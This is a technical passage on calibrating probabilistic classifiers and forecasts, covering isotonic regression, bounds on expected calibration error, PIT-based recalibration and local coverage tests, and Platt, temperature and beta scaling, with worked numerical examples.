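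A common check plots the observed number of cases in each class as bars beside the model's predictions. Here the two matched well for both the constant model and the negative binomial model. A constant model can always match the overall frequency, so Säilynoja and colleagues call such plots almost always useless for two-class data.

The isotonic curve was more informative, showing that the negative binomial model was underconfident when it predicted no roaches. The extended model's curve stayed within the 95% consistency band, and its predictions covered a wider range, which suggests better discrimination. A related plot of residuals against the initial number of roaches helped locate the problem by showing that the negative binomial model overestimated the chance of finding roaches in apartments that started with very few.

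Suorsa and Vehtari (2026), in *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence*, apply the same check to predictions of whether tumours will return after surgery. Many patients leave such a study before a recurrence, so their recurrence times are unknown. A PIT plot of the recurrence times then always shows a poor fit unless the analyst also models dropout or fills in the missing times. The paper's Bernoulli model avoids this problem by predicting, for each patient and year, whether the cancer will return that year if it has not already returned.

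The isotonic curve for this model stayed inside its consistency band. Most predictions were below 0.25, so Suorsa and Vehtari enlarged that part of the plot, and the curve stayed inside the band there too. They could not publish results from the real patients, so they simulated recurrences from a Bernoulli model fitted to the real data. The example therefore demonstrates the method more than it tests the model, since a model of the same kind should fit such data well.

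### A bound on the error for new cases

Rossellini and colleagues give a guarantee about calibration on new cases when each prediction is replaced with its PAV value, without assuming anything about how the labels depend on the predictions. The guarantee starts from the number of distinct fitted values, since fewer values mean larger blocks and more reliable averages.

An isotonic curve fitted to n binary labels takes at most about 0.88 n^(2/3) distinct values for large n. It reaches the maximum when the block averages are the fractions with the smallest denominators: 0 and 1 need one label each, 1/2 needs two, 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, and so on. For example, the 18 labels 0, 1000, 100, 10, 110, 1110, 1 give seven values, with block averages 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1.

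The earlier bound, from the paper on honest confidence bands, was 3n^(2/3). For n = 18 labels, that is about 21, which is more than the number of labels.

A bound on the number of distinct values in the fit also bounds its calibration error. Suppose the fit has k blocks, one for each distinct value, and block j contains a share P_j of the population. The block's average comes from about nP_j labels, so its typical error is of order 1/√(nP_j). Weighting this by P_j gives √(P_j/n). The sum over the k blocks is largest when all the shares are equal, which gives √(k/n). If k is of order n^(2/3), the ECE is at most of order n^(−1/6). PAV chooses its blocks after seeing the labels, so the proof has to bound the error for all possible intervals at once, which adds a factor of √(log n).

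Their proof also gives an explicit bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ECE ≤ 2[√(12kL/n) + 2k(L/3 + 2)/n], where L = log(2en/δ).

The table evaluates it for δ = 0.05 and the largest possible k.

| Labels | Most distinct values | Earlier bound, 3n^(2/3) | Bound on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 89 | 300 | 9.1 |
| 1 million | about 8,800 | 30,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | about 881,000 | 3 million | 1.07 |
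| 1 trillion | about 88 million | 300 million | 0.37 |

ECE is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative at a million labels and only drops below 1 at about 1.6 billion. Its value is theoretical, because it proves that the ECE of isotonic recalibration goes to zero for any distribution. Using the older count of distinct values gives the same rate but a bound about twice as large.

Real data should produce far fewer blocks. Rossellini and colleagues expect the number to grow like n^(1/3) when q increases steadily, based on a result for normally distributed noise and on their own simulations. The explicit bound holds for the observed number of blocks, which we can count. For a fit to a million labels with 100 blocks, the bound is 0.30. A rough calculation that treats the blocks as fixed gives a typical ECE of at most 0.004, so even this bound is very cautious.

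A 2023 result by van der Laan and colleagues gives a faster rate under a stronger assumption. If q has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to a finite total, the ECE is of order n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the error tenfold then takes a thousand times as many labels instead of a million. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, call such earlier guarantees distribution-free, while Rossellini and colleagues present theirs as, to their knowledge, the first nontrivial distribution-free bound on this ECE. The difference seems to be whether bounded variation counts as an assumption about the distribution.

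These guarantees apply to the recalibrated predictions, which only have to be right on average within each block. They don't make the isotonic curve an accurate estimate of q. In the earlier example, with predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 and reversed frequencies, PAV assigns 0.5 to everyone. These recalibrated predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the curve shows only half of the original error.

Bins chosen without looking at the labels have much stronger guarantees. With ten bins and 1,000 independent labels in each, Hoeffding's inequality implies that all ten observed frequencies are within 0.055 of the true ones with 95% probability. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, point out that such bounds fail for medical images, where a classifier labels every pixel and neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label. They derive a bound that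 allows for this dependence and report useful guarantees from as few as 50 images.

A different kind of guarantee gives an interval for each new case. We fit the isotonic curve twice with the new case added to the data, once with label 0 and once with label 1. One of the labels is correct, so one of the two fitted values comes from a curve calibrated on all the cases, including the new one. In the earlier eight-case example, a new prediction of 0.55 gets 1/3 with label 0 and 2/3 with label 1. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel extend this idea to numerical outcomes and show that the intervals shrink to zero width as the sample grows, under conditions that include monotonicity.

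### Why one-to-one maps have no such guarantee

Isotonic regression has its guarantee because it merges cases. Platt scaling, another common recalibration method, fits a smooth, strictly increasing S-shaped curve to the predictions, so different predictions stay different. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) that no such one-to-one method can guarantee a small ECE for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

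Two imaginary populations show why. In both, the predictions are spread evenly over a trillion values between 0 and 1. In the first population, each case with prediction p belongs to class 1 with probability p, so the classifier is calibrated. In the second, all cases with the same prediction have the same label, set in advance by a single biased coin toss for that value. For example, all cases with a prediction of 0.3700000001 might belong to class 1, and all those with the next value to class 0.

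A sample of 1,000 cases will almost certainly contain no prediction twice, so its labels look the same in both populations, and no test on such a sample can tell the populations apart. Yet the ECE is 0 in the first and about 1/3 in the second, where q(p) is always 0 or 1. A one-to-one map keeps all trillion values separate, so it cannot remove the second population's error. Isotonic regression merges billions of neighbouring values into each block, where the fixed labels average out, and its output has a small ECE in both populations.

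Assuming that q never decreases rules out the second population, which nobody expects a real classifier to behave like. Without some assumption of this kind, we can't estimate the ECE of a classifier whose predictions almost never repeat.

### Calibration measures that can be tested and used

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) look for a measure without this problem. They call a measure testable if we can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. The ECE is actionable because, if we act whenever the prediction exceeds a threshold, it bounds how far our expected loss can be above the lowest that any rule based on the predictions could achieve. But it isn't testable for continuous predictions.

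The distance from calibration, by contrast, can be estimated from data, but a small value doesn't guarantee good decisions. It is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. Suppose 75% of cases belong to class 1, and a classifier predicts 0.74 for all of those and 0.76 for the rest. Changing every prediction to 0.75 would make the classifier perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01. But anyone who uses 0.75 as the threshold for acting will make the wrong decision in every case.

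Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, looks at intervals of predictions instead of single values:

largest value over all intervals I of |E[(Y − p) · 1(p in I)]|.

For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, an interval that contains only 0.1 gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and one that contains both predictions gives 0 because the errors cancel. The Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore 0.05, half the ECE. In the example with 0.74 and 0.76, the error is about 0.195, so it detects the problem.

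To estimate it, we sort the cases by prediction, keep a running total of Y − p starting from 0, and divide the difference between the total's highest and lowest points by n. For a calibrated classifier with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate averages about 0.65/√n by chance alone, or 0.0065 with 10,000 labels. If we instead estimated the ECE by comparing each label with its own prediction, the average would stay at 1/3 however many labels we had.

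Twice the Cutoff Calibration Error is an upper bound on the loss we could avoid by remapping the predictions with a non-decreasing function. Rossellini and colleagues consider the restriction to non-decreasing functions reasonable, since nobody would carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50% but leave it at home when rain is more likely. They also prove a finite-sample bound on the Cutoff Calibration Error for isotonic regression, and give an example in which Platt scaling fails to control this error even with unlimited data.

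The Cutoff Calibration Error itself does not assume that q is monotone, so it can reveal errors that the isotonic curve hides. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, the isotonic curve looks almost perfect, but the Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.105, half of the true error of 0.21.

The Cutoff Calibration Error gives a weaker guarantee for decisions if we also allow remappings that reverse the order of predictions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that a guarantee against all remappings requires raising this measure to a power of at most 2/3, so the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). The paper proposes another measure, SCDL, which is testable for every distribution and covers all remappings. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that its measure, rankECE, is also testable and actionable.

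## Estimating the distribution of the transform by monotone regression

Isotonic regression of labels on predictions assumes that q(p) never decreases. We can also use monotone regression to estimate G, the distribution function of the PIT. This needs no such assumption, because P(Z ≤ a) can't decrease as a increases. If the outcome is continuous, we can also use the estimate of G to correct the forecasts. With a two-class label, this correction works only if we estimate G separately for cases with different predictions or different features.

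### One correction for all cases

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) uses G to correct forecasts of continuous outcomes. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the 95% quantiles of their forecasts, G(0.95) is about 0.8, so we should relabel those quantiles as 80% quantiles. Doing this at every level replaces each predictive distribution function F(y) with G(F(y)).

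To estimate G, they compute the PIT value Z_i for each case in a calibration set of labelled cases not used to train the model. They pair each Z_i with Ĝ(Z_i), the share of PIT values that are at most Z_i, and fit an isotonic regression to the pairs. Because Ĝ(Z_i) already rises with Z_i, PAV merges nothing and the fit passes through every pair. The estimate is therefore as accurate as an ordinary empirical distribution function.

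The corrected forecasts have a uniform PIT if G is known exactly and continuous. The PIT of a corrected forecast is G(F(Y)) = G(Z), and a continuous variable transformed by its own distribution function is uniform.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight public data sets with between 194 and 8,192 cases, using a random quarter of each for testing and averaging over five splits. They measured calibration error as the sum of squared differences between a set of levels and the share of PIT values below each. For a Bayesian neural network, the correction reduced the error on all eight data sets, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on a data set about cars. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six and raised it slightly on the other two, from 0.053 to 0.057 and from 0.073 to 0.083.

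The method can't improve a forecast whose PIT is already uniform, because then G(a) = a and the correction changes nothing. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* gives the long-run forecast as an example.

### Why the correction fails for a two-class label

For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, G(0.1) = 0.144. A prediction of 0.9 gives class 0 a probability of F(0) = 0.1, which the correction changes to 0.144. The prediction therefore becomes 0.856, although the true frequency is 0.8. By symmetry, a prediction of 0.1 becomes 0.144, although the true frequency is 0.2. The correction removes less than half of each error.

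G(Z) is still uniform here, but it is no longer the PIT of the corrected forecast. For example, after a prediction of 0.1 and a label of 0, Z is uniform between 0 and 0.9. G has slope 1.444 up to 0.1 and slope 0.889 after that, so G(Z) falls between 0 and 0.856 but is not uniform on that interval. We draw the randomized PIT of the corrected forecast uniformly from the same interval, so its distribution differs from that of G(Z). Across all forecasts, the density of this new PIT is 1.16 near the two ends and 0.94 in the middle, so the U shape is shallower but still there.

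The 0.1/0.9 classifier is a counterexample to the claim by Kock, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings*, that G(F(y)) has a uniform randomized PIT in general. Kuleshov and colleagues don't make this claim for labels. For two classes, they estimate a different function, the frequency of class 1 at each prediction, which isotonic regression of labels on predictions gives directly.

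Repeating the correction helps in this example. If we re-estimate G after each round, the prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.856, then 0.832, 0.820 and 0.812, approaching 0.8. Each round removes about two-fifths of the remaining error.

A single round of correction can also make an accurate prediction worse. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.5 and 0.8. Then G(0.5) = 0.528, so the correction moves the accurate prediction of 0.5 to 0.472, while it moves 0.9 only to 0.85. This happens because the same function G corrects both groups, so the error in one group affects the correction for the other.

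A similar gap between the transformed PIT and the corrected forecast appears in Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026), *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*. Their method applies to models that output a set of random samples instead of a formula for F. With n calibration cases, they estimate G(a) by

(1 + number of PIT values at most a)/(n + 1),

and prove a calibration guarantee that holds for any n, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee applies to the transformed PIT values. The predictive distribution that the method outputs is a slightly adjusted version, because it has to put its probability on a finite number of samples. With many samples, each jump is small and the adjustment matters little. A two-class label has only two jumps, which together cover the whole interval.

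### Conditioning on the features

Let G(a|x) = P(Z ≤ a | X = x) be the distribution function of the PIT among cases with features x. Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, prove for continuous outcomes that the predictive distribution at x is correct exactly when

G(a|x) = a for every a between 0 and 1.

This is because all cases with the same features have the same predictive distribution. For a single F, a uniform PIT implies that F is correct, so errors at different values of x cannot cancel. Mackay, Richards and Jonathan (2026), in *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models*, give an equivalent condition, that the PIT is uniform over all cases and independent of the features.

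Zhao and colleagues also show that the pooled PIT can be uniform even when a model ignores some of the information in the features. This happens if the model gives the right distribution of the outcome given the information it does use. In their experiment, an outcome Y was normal with mean X₁ + X₂ and variance 1, where X₁ and X₂ were standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. They trained one model on both features and another on X₁ alone, using 10,000 training cases and 5,000 validation cases. On 200 test cases, the PIT histograms of both models looked uniform.

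We can calculate how wrong the second model should be. Given X₁ alone, Y has mean 1.8X₁ and variance 1.36. At X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, an ideal model without X₂ predicts a mean of 0, but the true mean is 1, so only 16% of outcomes fall below the predicted median and G(0.5|x) is 0.16. At X₁ = 0 and X₂ = −1, G(0.5|x) is 0.84. The two errors cancel in a pooled histogram but not in G(0.5|x), which is computed separately at each x.

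If every x occurred many times, we could estimate G(a|x) by counting. With continuous features, hardly any two cases have the same x, so Zhao and colleagues use regression to borrow information from nearby cases:

1. Compute Z_i for each case in a held-out set.
2. Choose a grid of levels a, such as 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.95.
3. At each level, set W_i = 1 if Z_i ≤ a and W_i = 0 otherwise.
4. Regress W on the features. The average of W among cases with features x is G(a|x), so the fitted value estimates it.
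5. Plot the estimates at a chosen x against a, and compare the curve with the diagonal.

A curve above the diagonal means outcomes at x tend to be lower than predicted, and a curve below it means they tend to be higher. An S-shaped curve that crosses the diagonal means the predictive distribution is too wide or too narrow. Step 4 can use any regression method, including random forests and neural networks, so the procedure also works for images and other complex inputs.

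### Testing calibration at a point

The local coverage test measures the distance between the estimated curve and the diagonal by

T(x) = average over the levels a of (Ĝ(a|x) − a)².

Sampling noise makes T(x) positive even for a perfect model, and the size of T(x) depends on the regression method. Zhao and colleagues therefore simulate the critical value. They keep the features, replace every Z_i with a new uniform random number, refit all the regressions and recompute T(x), repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the observed one. With 20 levels and 500 repetitions, this takes 10,000 regression fits.

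A global version averages T(x) over the test cases. In the two-feature experiment it gave p = 0.004 for the model without X₂ and p = 0.894 for the model with both features. The local tests rejected the first model over most of the feature space, except near the line X₂ = 0.8X₁, where leaving out X₂ doesn't shift the mean.

Zhao and colleagues recommend running the global test first and the local tests only if it rejects. Because local tests at many points produce some false alarms, they suggest the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections.

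A rejection at x doesn't prove that the prediction at exactly x is wrong. The simulation treats the model as correct everywhere, and the regression uses data from neighbouring cases, so an error nearby can also raise T(x). Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, prove that if the regression uses only cases within some distance of x, the p-value is valid for testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is correct throughout that neighbourhood.

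Mackay and colleagues prefer to avoid the extra regression, which adds another model to fit and check. They divide the feature space into regions and test whether the PIT is uniform in each. This is simpler, but errors can still cancel within a region. They also consider general tests of independence between the PIT and the features. Such tests often detect dependence well but do little to explain what is wrong with the model.

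### One regression for every level

Separate regressions at each level can give inconsistent estimates. At some x, the estimate of G(0.3|x) might be 0.35 and the estimate of G(0.4|x) only 0.33, which would give the values between 0.3 and 0.4 a negative probability. Running PAV across the levels at that x would fix this by setting both estimates to 0.34. Dey and colleagues instead use a method called Cal-PIT, which fits a single regression that never decreases in a. In the published version of their paper, Cal-PIT is the algorithm within a framework called LADaR (local amortized diagnostics and reshaping).

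For each calibration case, Cal-PIT draws several random levels a between 0 and 1 and records whether Z_i ≤ a. It then regresses these indicators on the features and the level, usually with a monotonic neural network, whose structure prevents the output from falling as the level rises. Drawing more levels per case helps the network learn the shape of the curve, but it doesn't replace having more cases, because all the indicators for one case come from the same Z_i.

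The monotonicity constraint in a always holds, whereas the assumption that q(p) increases may fail. The constraint does not restrict how G(a|x) changes with x, so that part of the estimate depends entirely on the regression method.

The fitted function also corrects the forecast:

F̃(y|x) = Ĝ(F(y|x)|x).

If Ĝ were exact, F̃ would be the true distribution, because F(Y|x) ≤ F(y|x) exactly when Y ≤ y, apart from events of probability zero. This equivalence requires a continuous outcome and an original forecast that gives some probability to every range where outcomes can occur. Dey and colleagues bound the mean squared error of F̃ by a constant times the mean squared error of the regression. The constant is the largest ratio of the true density to the predicted one, so the bound is weak if the original forecast gives very little probability to fairly common outcomes.

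Their main experiment concerned redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance, which astronomers estimate from its brightness and colours. The original forecast, trainZ, gave every galaxy the same distribution, that of all redshifts in the training data. Its pooled PIT was close to uniform, so a single correction for all galaxies would have changed almost nothing.

With about 44,000 calibration galaxies, Cal-PIT reduced the loss from about −0.8 to −10.71. The loss measures the squared distance between the estimated and true densities, minus an unknown constant, so it can be negative and lower values are better. The best of the 11 other methods in the same benchmark scored −10.60, and Dey and colleagues note that that method's designers had optimized it for this loss.

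trainZ contained no information about individual galaxies, so all such information in the recalibrated forecast came from the regression. Recalibrating a forecast like this means building a new predictive model from the calibration data.

### Correcting the tails with two parameters

A flexible regression needs many cases, especially for rare outcomes. To estimate G(0.001|x) by counting, we need cases that are close to x and also have PIT values below 0.001. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, reduce the requirement by restricting the shape of the curve at each x. They use the Kumaraswamy distribution,

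G(a|x) = 1 − (1 − a^r)^s,

where r and s are positive numbers that depend on x. (The original notation uses a and b for these parameters.) With r = s = 1, G(a|x) = a and the correction changes nothing. A neural network or another flexible method learns how r and s vary with the features.

Suppose r = 1 and s = 2 at some x. Then G(0.5|x) = 0.75, so three-quarters of outcomes fall below the predicted median. The corrected probability of an outcome in the top 5% of the predictive distribution is 0.05², or 0.25%. We can therefore estimate tail probabilities by fitting r and s mostly to ordinary outcomes, but the estimates will be wrong if the true curve has a different shape.

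Cucuzzella and colleagues separate the resulting error into an approximation error, which comes from the restricted shape and doesn't shrink with more data, and an estimation error, which comes from learning r and s and does shrink. If the approximation error is small relative to the tail probability, their method can estimate far smaller tail probabilities than local counting can with the same number of cases.

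They applied the method to the U.S. National Hurricane Center's forecasts of storm intensity 24 hours ahead. The original predictive distribution was normal, centred on the official forecast, with a spread based on ten years of forecast errors. The features were 14 measurements, such as wind shear, humidity and current intensity, at three times over the previous 12 hours. The calibration set had 2,395 sequences from 171 Atlantic storms between 2000 and 2015, and the test set had 1,274 sequences from 95 storms between 2016 and 2022.

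The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the mean forecast, in knots, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores of the events Y ≤ t over all thresholds t. The upper-tail CRPS includes only high thresholds. Lower values are better for all of these scores.

| Measure | Official forecast | After the two-parameter correction |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all storms | 12.11 | 12.05 |
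| RMSE, rapidly intensifying storms | 19.74 | 19.26 |
| CRPS, all storms | 6.72 | 6.65 |
| Upper-tail CRPS, all storms | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Upper-tail CRPS, category 3 to 5 hurricanes | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The fully flexible version of LADaR raised the overall RMSE to 12.96, so it made the official forecasts worse. The two-parameter correction noticeably improved the upper tail but improved the overall scores by only about 1% or less. Sequences from the same storm resemble each other, so the 1,274 test cases contain much less information than the same number of independent cases would, and improvements of 1% could easily be due to chance.

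In a two-class version of the hurricane example, forecasters may want the probability that a storm's intensity will be at most 63 knots, just below hurricane strength. If the original forecast puts this probability at F(63|x) = 0.7, the corrected probability is Ĝ(0.7|x). Cucuzzella and colleagues point out that the error of the corrected probability equals the error of Ĝ at the level 0.7.

### The two-class case

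Dey and colleagues say that Cal-PIT assumes a continuous outcome and does not apply to classification. With the randomized PIT, however, we can work out G(a|x) for a two-class label. Let p be the classifier's prediction at x, strictly between 0 and 1, and let q(x) be the true probability of class 1 given x. The density of Z at x again has two levels, (1 − q(x))/(1 − p) below 1 − p and q(x)/p above it. Therefore

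G(a|x) = a(1 − q(x))/(1 − p) for a up to 1 − p,

G(a|x) = 1 − q(x) + (a − 1 + p)q(x)/p for a above 1 − p.

These are two line segments that meet at a = 1 − p. At that point,

G(1 − p|x) = 1 − q(x).

We know p, so q(x) is the only unknown in G(a|x). We can compute G(a|x) at every level a from an estimate of q(x), or estimate q(x) from an estimate of G(1 − p|x). Estimating the conditional distribution of the PIT is therefore the same task as estimating the class probability.

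At level a = 1 − p, Z is at most a exactly when the label is 0, so the indicator W equals 1 − Y. Regressing W on the features therefore means training a new classifier on the calibration set.

The correction also works when we condition on x. The original probability of class 0 is F(0|x) = 1 − p, and the corrected probability is G(1 − p|x) = 1 − q(x), so the prediction p becomes q(x). If we condition only on the prediction, the same argument gives q(p), the calibration curve.

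Suppose the messages that the 0.1/0.9 classifier scores at 0.9 come equally often from unknown and known senders. Of these messages, 95% of those from unknown senders and 65% of those from known senders are spam, which gives the overall 80%.

| How we estimate G | Corrected value of the prediction 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Over all cases | 0.856 |
| Given the prediction | 0.80 |
| Given the prediction and an unknown sender | 0.95 |
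| Given the prediction and a known sender | 0.65 |

Conditioning on the prediction is enough for ordinary calibration. Requiring G(a|x) = a, which conditions on all the features, is much stricter because it holds only if the prediction equals the true posterior probability.

The test statistic T(x) has a simple form here as well. The difference G(a|x) − a is zero at a = 0 and a = 1, and changes along straight lines to p − q(x) at a = 1 − p. Its square, averaged over all levels, is

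(p − q(x))²/3,

whatever the position of the corner. The average of this over all cases is one-third of E[(p − q(X))²], the amount by which the classifier's Brier score exceeds the score of the true posterior probabilities. The global coverage test for a two-class label therefore checks whether the features contain information that could improve the classifier.

For example, a classifier that predicts 0.5 for every case is calibrated when the features separate two equally large groups with true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8. The statistic is (0.5 − 0.2)²/3 = 0.03 in both groups. Three times that is 0.09, the difference between the classifier's Brier score of 0.25 and the best possible score of 0.16.

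Using the PIT has no advantage for estimating q(x). At levels other than 1 − p, the indicator W depends partly on the random number V, so it contains less information about q(x) than the label. If p and q(x) are both 0.5, estimating q(x) from the indicator at a = 0.25 takes three times as many cases as estimating it from the labels. A regression over all levels must also fit the corner at 1 − p, whose position changes with the prediction. The Kumaraswamy curve is smooth and can't have a corner, so its fit need not give the right value at 1 − p even with unlimited data. It is simpler to regress the labels on the features, with the original prediction as an input.

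The nearest-neighbour method of Kock and colleagues, designed for both discrete and continuous outcomes, estimates the PIT distribution at x from the PIT values of the k most similar calibration cases. If those cases all have the same prediction p, the share with Z ≤ 1 − p is the share with label 0. The corrected prediction is then the fraction of the neighbours in class 1, which is also what a standard k-nearest-neighbour classifier would predict.

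### How much depends on the regression

The simulated p-values remain valid for the global hypothesis even if the regression method is poor. If the model is correct everywhere, the PIT values are uniform and independent of the features, so replacing them with new uniform numbers reproduces their distribution. The test applies the same regression method to the real and simulated data, so the method's weaknesses affect both equally.

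A poor regression can still miss real errors. Suppose we change the prediction of 0.9 in the spam example to 0.8, which makes it calibrated. With 100 messages from unknown senders, the frequency of 95% is almost four standard errors above the predicted 80%. A regression that includes the sender will probably detect this error. If it includes neither the sender nor anything related to it, it will miss the error no matter how many messages we have. Zhao and colleagues found that the power of their tests was related to the regression's prediction error, and they recommend choosing the method with the lowest error on validation data.

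Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that their maps can make the original forecast worse if the calibration data lack important predictors. The single correction for all cases is an extreme example because it uses no features. It moved a correct prediction of 0.5 to 0.472.

With more features, the regression needs more calibration cases to reach the same accuracy. Cucuzzella and colleagues use a standard rate for the error, N^(−β/(2β+d)), where N is the number of calibration cases, d the number of features and β the smoothness of the function they estimate. With β = 1, which roughly means that the function has no sudden jumps, halving the error takes 8 times as many cases with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten. The error shrinks faster if the features vary together in only a few ways, or if the function is smoother.

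Without any such assumption, no method can check calibration at every x. If no combination of features occurs twice, we can't tell from a sample whether the labels are random or fixed by the features. The same problem arises in estimating the ECE when predictions almost never repeat. A filter that predicts 0.8 for every message is correct at every x if each message is spam with probability 0.8, but wrong at every x if the features fix each label and 80% of the combinations, scattered without any pattern, are spam. Wang and colleagues cite a related result, that no method can guarantee prediction intervals with exact coverage at every x for all distributions, and aim for calibration over all cases instead.

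The second population is more plausible when x contains many features. The full text of an email often settles whether it is spam, so q(x) may be close to 0 or 1 for most messages, though a good classifier could learn the pattern. A filter that gives 0.8 to a large group of messages, 80% of them spam, is calibrated at that value but wrong by this stricter standard for nearly every message in it. If the local test rejects such a filter, the filter's probabilities may still match the observed frequencies, and the rejection may only mean that a better classifier is possible.

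## Other monotone calibration maps and how they compare in experiments

To correct a classifier, we replace each prediction p with m(p), where m is a calibration map estimated from labelled cases. Isotonic regression allows any non-decreasing map. Parametric methods fix the general shape of the map and estimate only one to three parameters. They need fewer labelled cases, but some error always remains if the true calibration curve has a different shape.

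### Temperature and Platt scaling

Both methods are easiest to describe in terms of the log-odds L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at p = ½ and have no upper or lower limit. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling uses

m(p) = σ(L(p)/T),

where the temperature T is usually the value that minimizes the log loss on the calibration set. The map is increasing for every T above 0. A temperature above 1 pulls predictions towards ½, which corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 pushes them away from ½.

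For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, L(0.9) = 2.197 and the true frequency of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.386. The right temperature is therefore 2.197/1.386 = 1.585, which changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2.

Temperature scaling never moves a prediction of ½, so it can't correct a classifier that gives one class too much probability throughout. Suppose the predictions are 0.3 and 0.9 and the true frequencies are again 0.2 and 0.8. With unlimited data, the best temperature is 1.25, which lowers 0.9 to 0.853 but also raises 0.3 to 0.337, farther from 0.2.

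Platt scaling adds a constant:

m(p) = σ(aL(p) + b),

which is increasing if a is above 0. With a = 0.91 and b = −0.61, it corrects both predictions in the last example.

John Platt designed the method for support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities, but many programs apply the same formula to p, as σ(γp + δ) with γ above 0. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) show in *Beyond sigmoids* that this form is exact if the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance. Probabilities between 0 and 1 can't be normally distributed. This family also doesn't include the map m(p) = p, so it can make a calibrated classifier less calibrated. If the predictions of a calibrated classifier are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit has γ = 5.2 and changes 0.7 to 0.74 and 0.99 to 0.93. The log-odds version can leave the predictions unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0.

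The two versions also extrapolate differently. Both correct the 0.1/0.9 classifier perfectly, but if it later predicts 0.99, the log-odds version gives 0.948 and the other gives 0.845. An isotonic fit held constant above 0.9 gives 0.8. We can't determine which is right from labels for predictions of 0.1 and 0.9.

### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues proposed a map with three parameters:

m(p) = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c).

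The expression inside the brackets has derivative a/p + b/(1 − p), so the map is non-decreasing if a and b are both at least 0. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the log-odds, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves every prediction unchanged. The formula comes from assuming that the scores in each class follow beta distributions, but it only requires the ratio of the two densities to have the form that beta distributions would give.

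Such a correction is exact for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent, when its inputs are k copies of one feature. The classifier then counts the same evidence k times, which multiplies the log-odds by k. Beta calibration with a = b = 1/k and c = 0 reverses this. The 0.1/0.9 classifier needs a = b = 0.631, as if it had counted its evidence about 1.6 times.

On a plot of corrected log-odds against original log-odds, Platt scaling gives a straight line. Beta calibration gives a curve with slope a(1 − p) + bp, which changes steadily from a at low predictions to b at high ones. It can therefore correct low and high predictions by different amounts, but unlike isotonic regression, it can't produce a curve that is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. Beta calibration with positive a and b, temperature scaling, and Platt scaling on the log-odds all leave predictions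 of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged, so they can't correct a classifier that is certain and wrong.

Kull and colleagues also turned the beta map into a calibration test. The test compares the area between the fitted map and the diagonal with the areas expected for a calibrated classifier. They note that it can miss miscalibration if the true curve is far from the diagonal but the best beta map is close to it.

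### Variants of isotonic regression

Isotonic regression often produces fitted values of exactly 0 or 1, which can make the log loss infinite. In the earlier eight-case example, this would happen with a new case with prediction 0.75 and label 0, because its fitted value would be 1. Isotonic regression can also change the AUC by creating ties, whereas strictly increasing maps leave it unchanged.

Centred isotonic regression removes most ties by placing each block's frequency at the block's average prediction and joining these points with straight lines. In the example, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.17, 0.33 and 0.40 instead of all becoming 0.33. The lowest and highest calibrated values are still 0 and 1.

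Venn-Abers prediction avoids these extremes. It takes the two isotonic values described earlier, p₀ with the new case labelled 0 and p₁ with it labelled 1, and combines them into

p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

For a new prediction of 0.9 in the eight-case example, p₀ is 2/3 and p₁ is 1, so the result is 0.75.

Near-isotonic regression permits decreases but penalizes them. It chooses the fitted values r₁, …, rₙ that minimize

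½ Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ Σ max(rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁, 0).

With λ = 0, each fitted value equals its own label. As λ increases, neighbouring values that are out of order move towards each other and merge when they meet. Merged values never separate, and the fit eventually becomes ordinary isotonic regression. Suppose two groups of 100 cases have predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 and observed frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4. If we treat each group as a single block, λ = 5 gives fitted values of 0.55 and 0.45, and λ = 10 merges them at 0.5.

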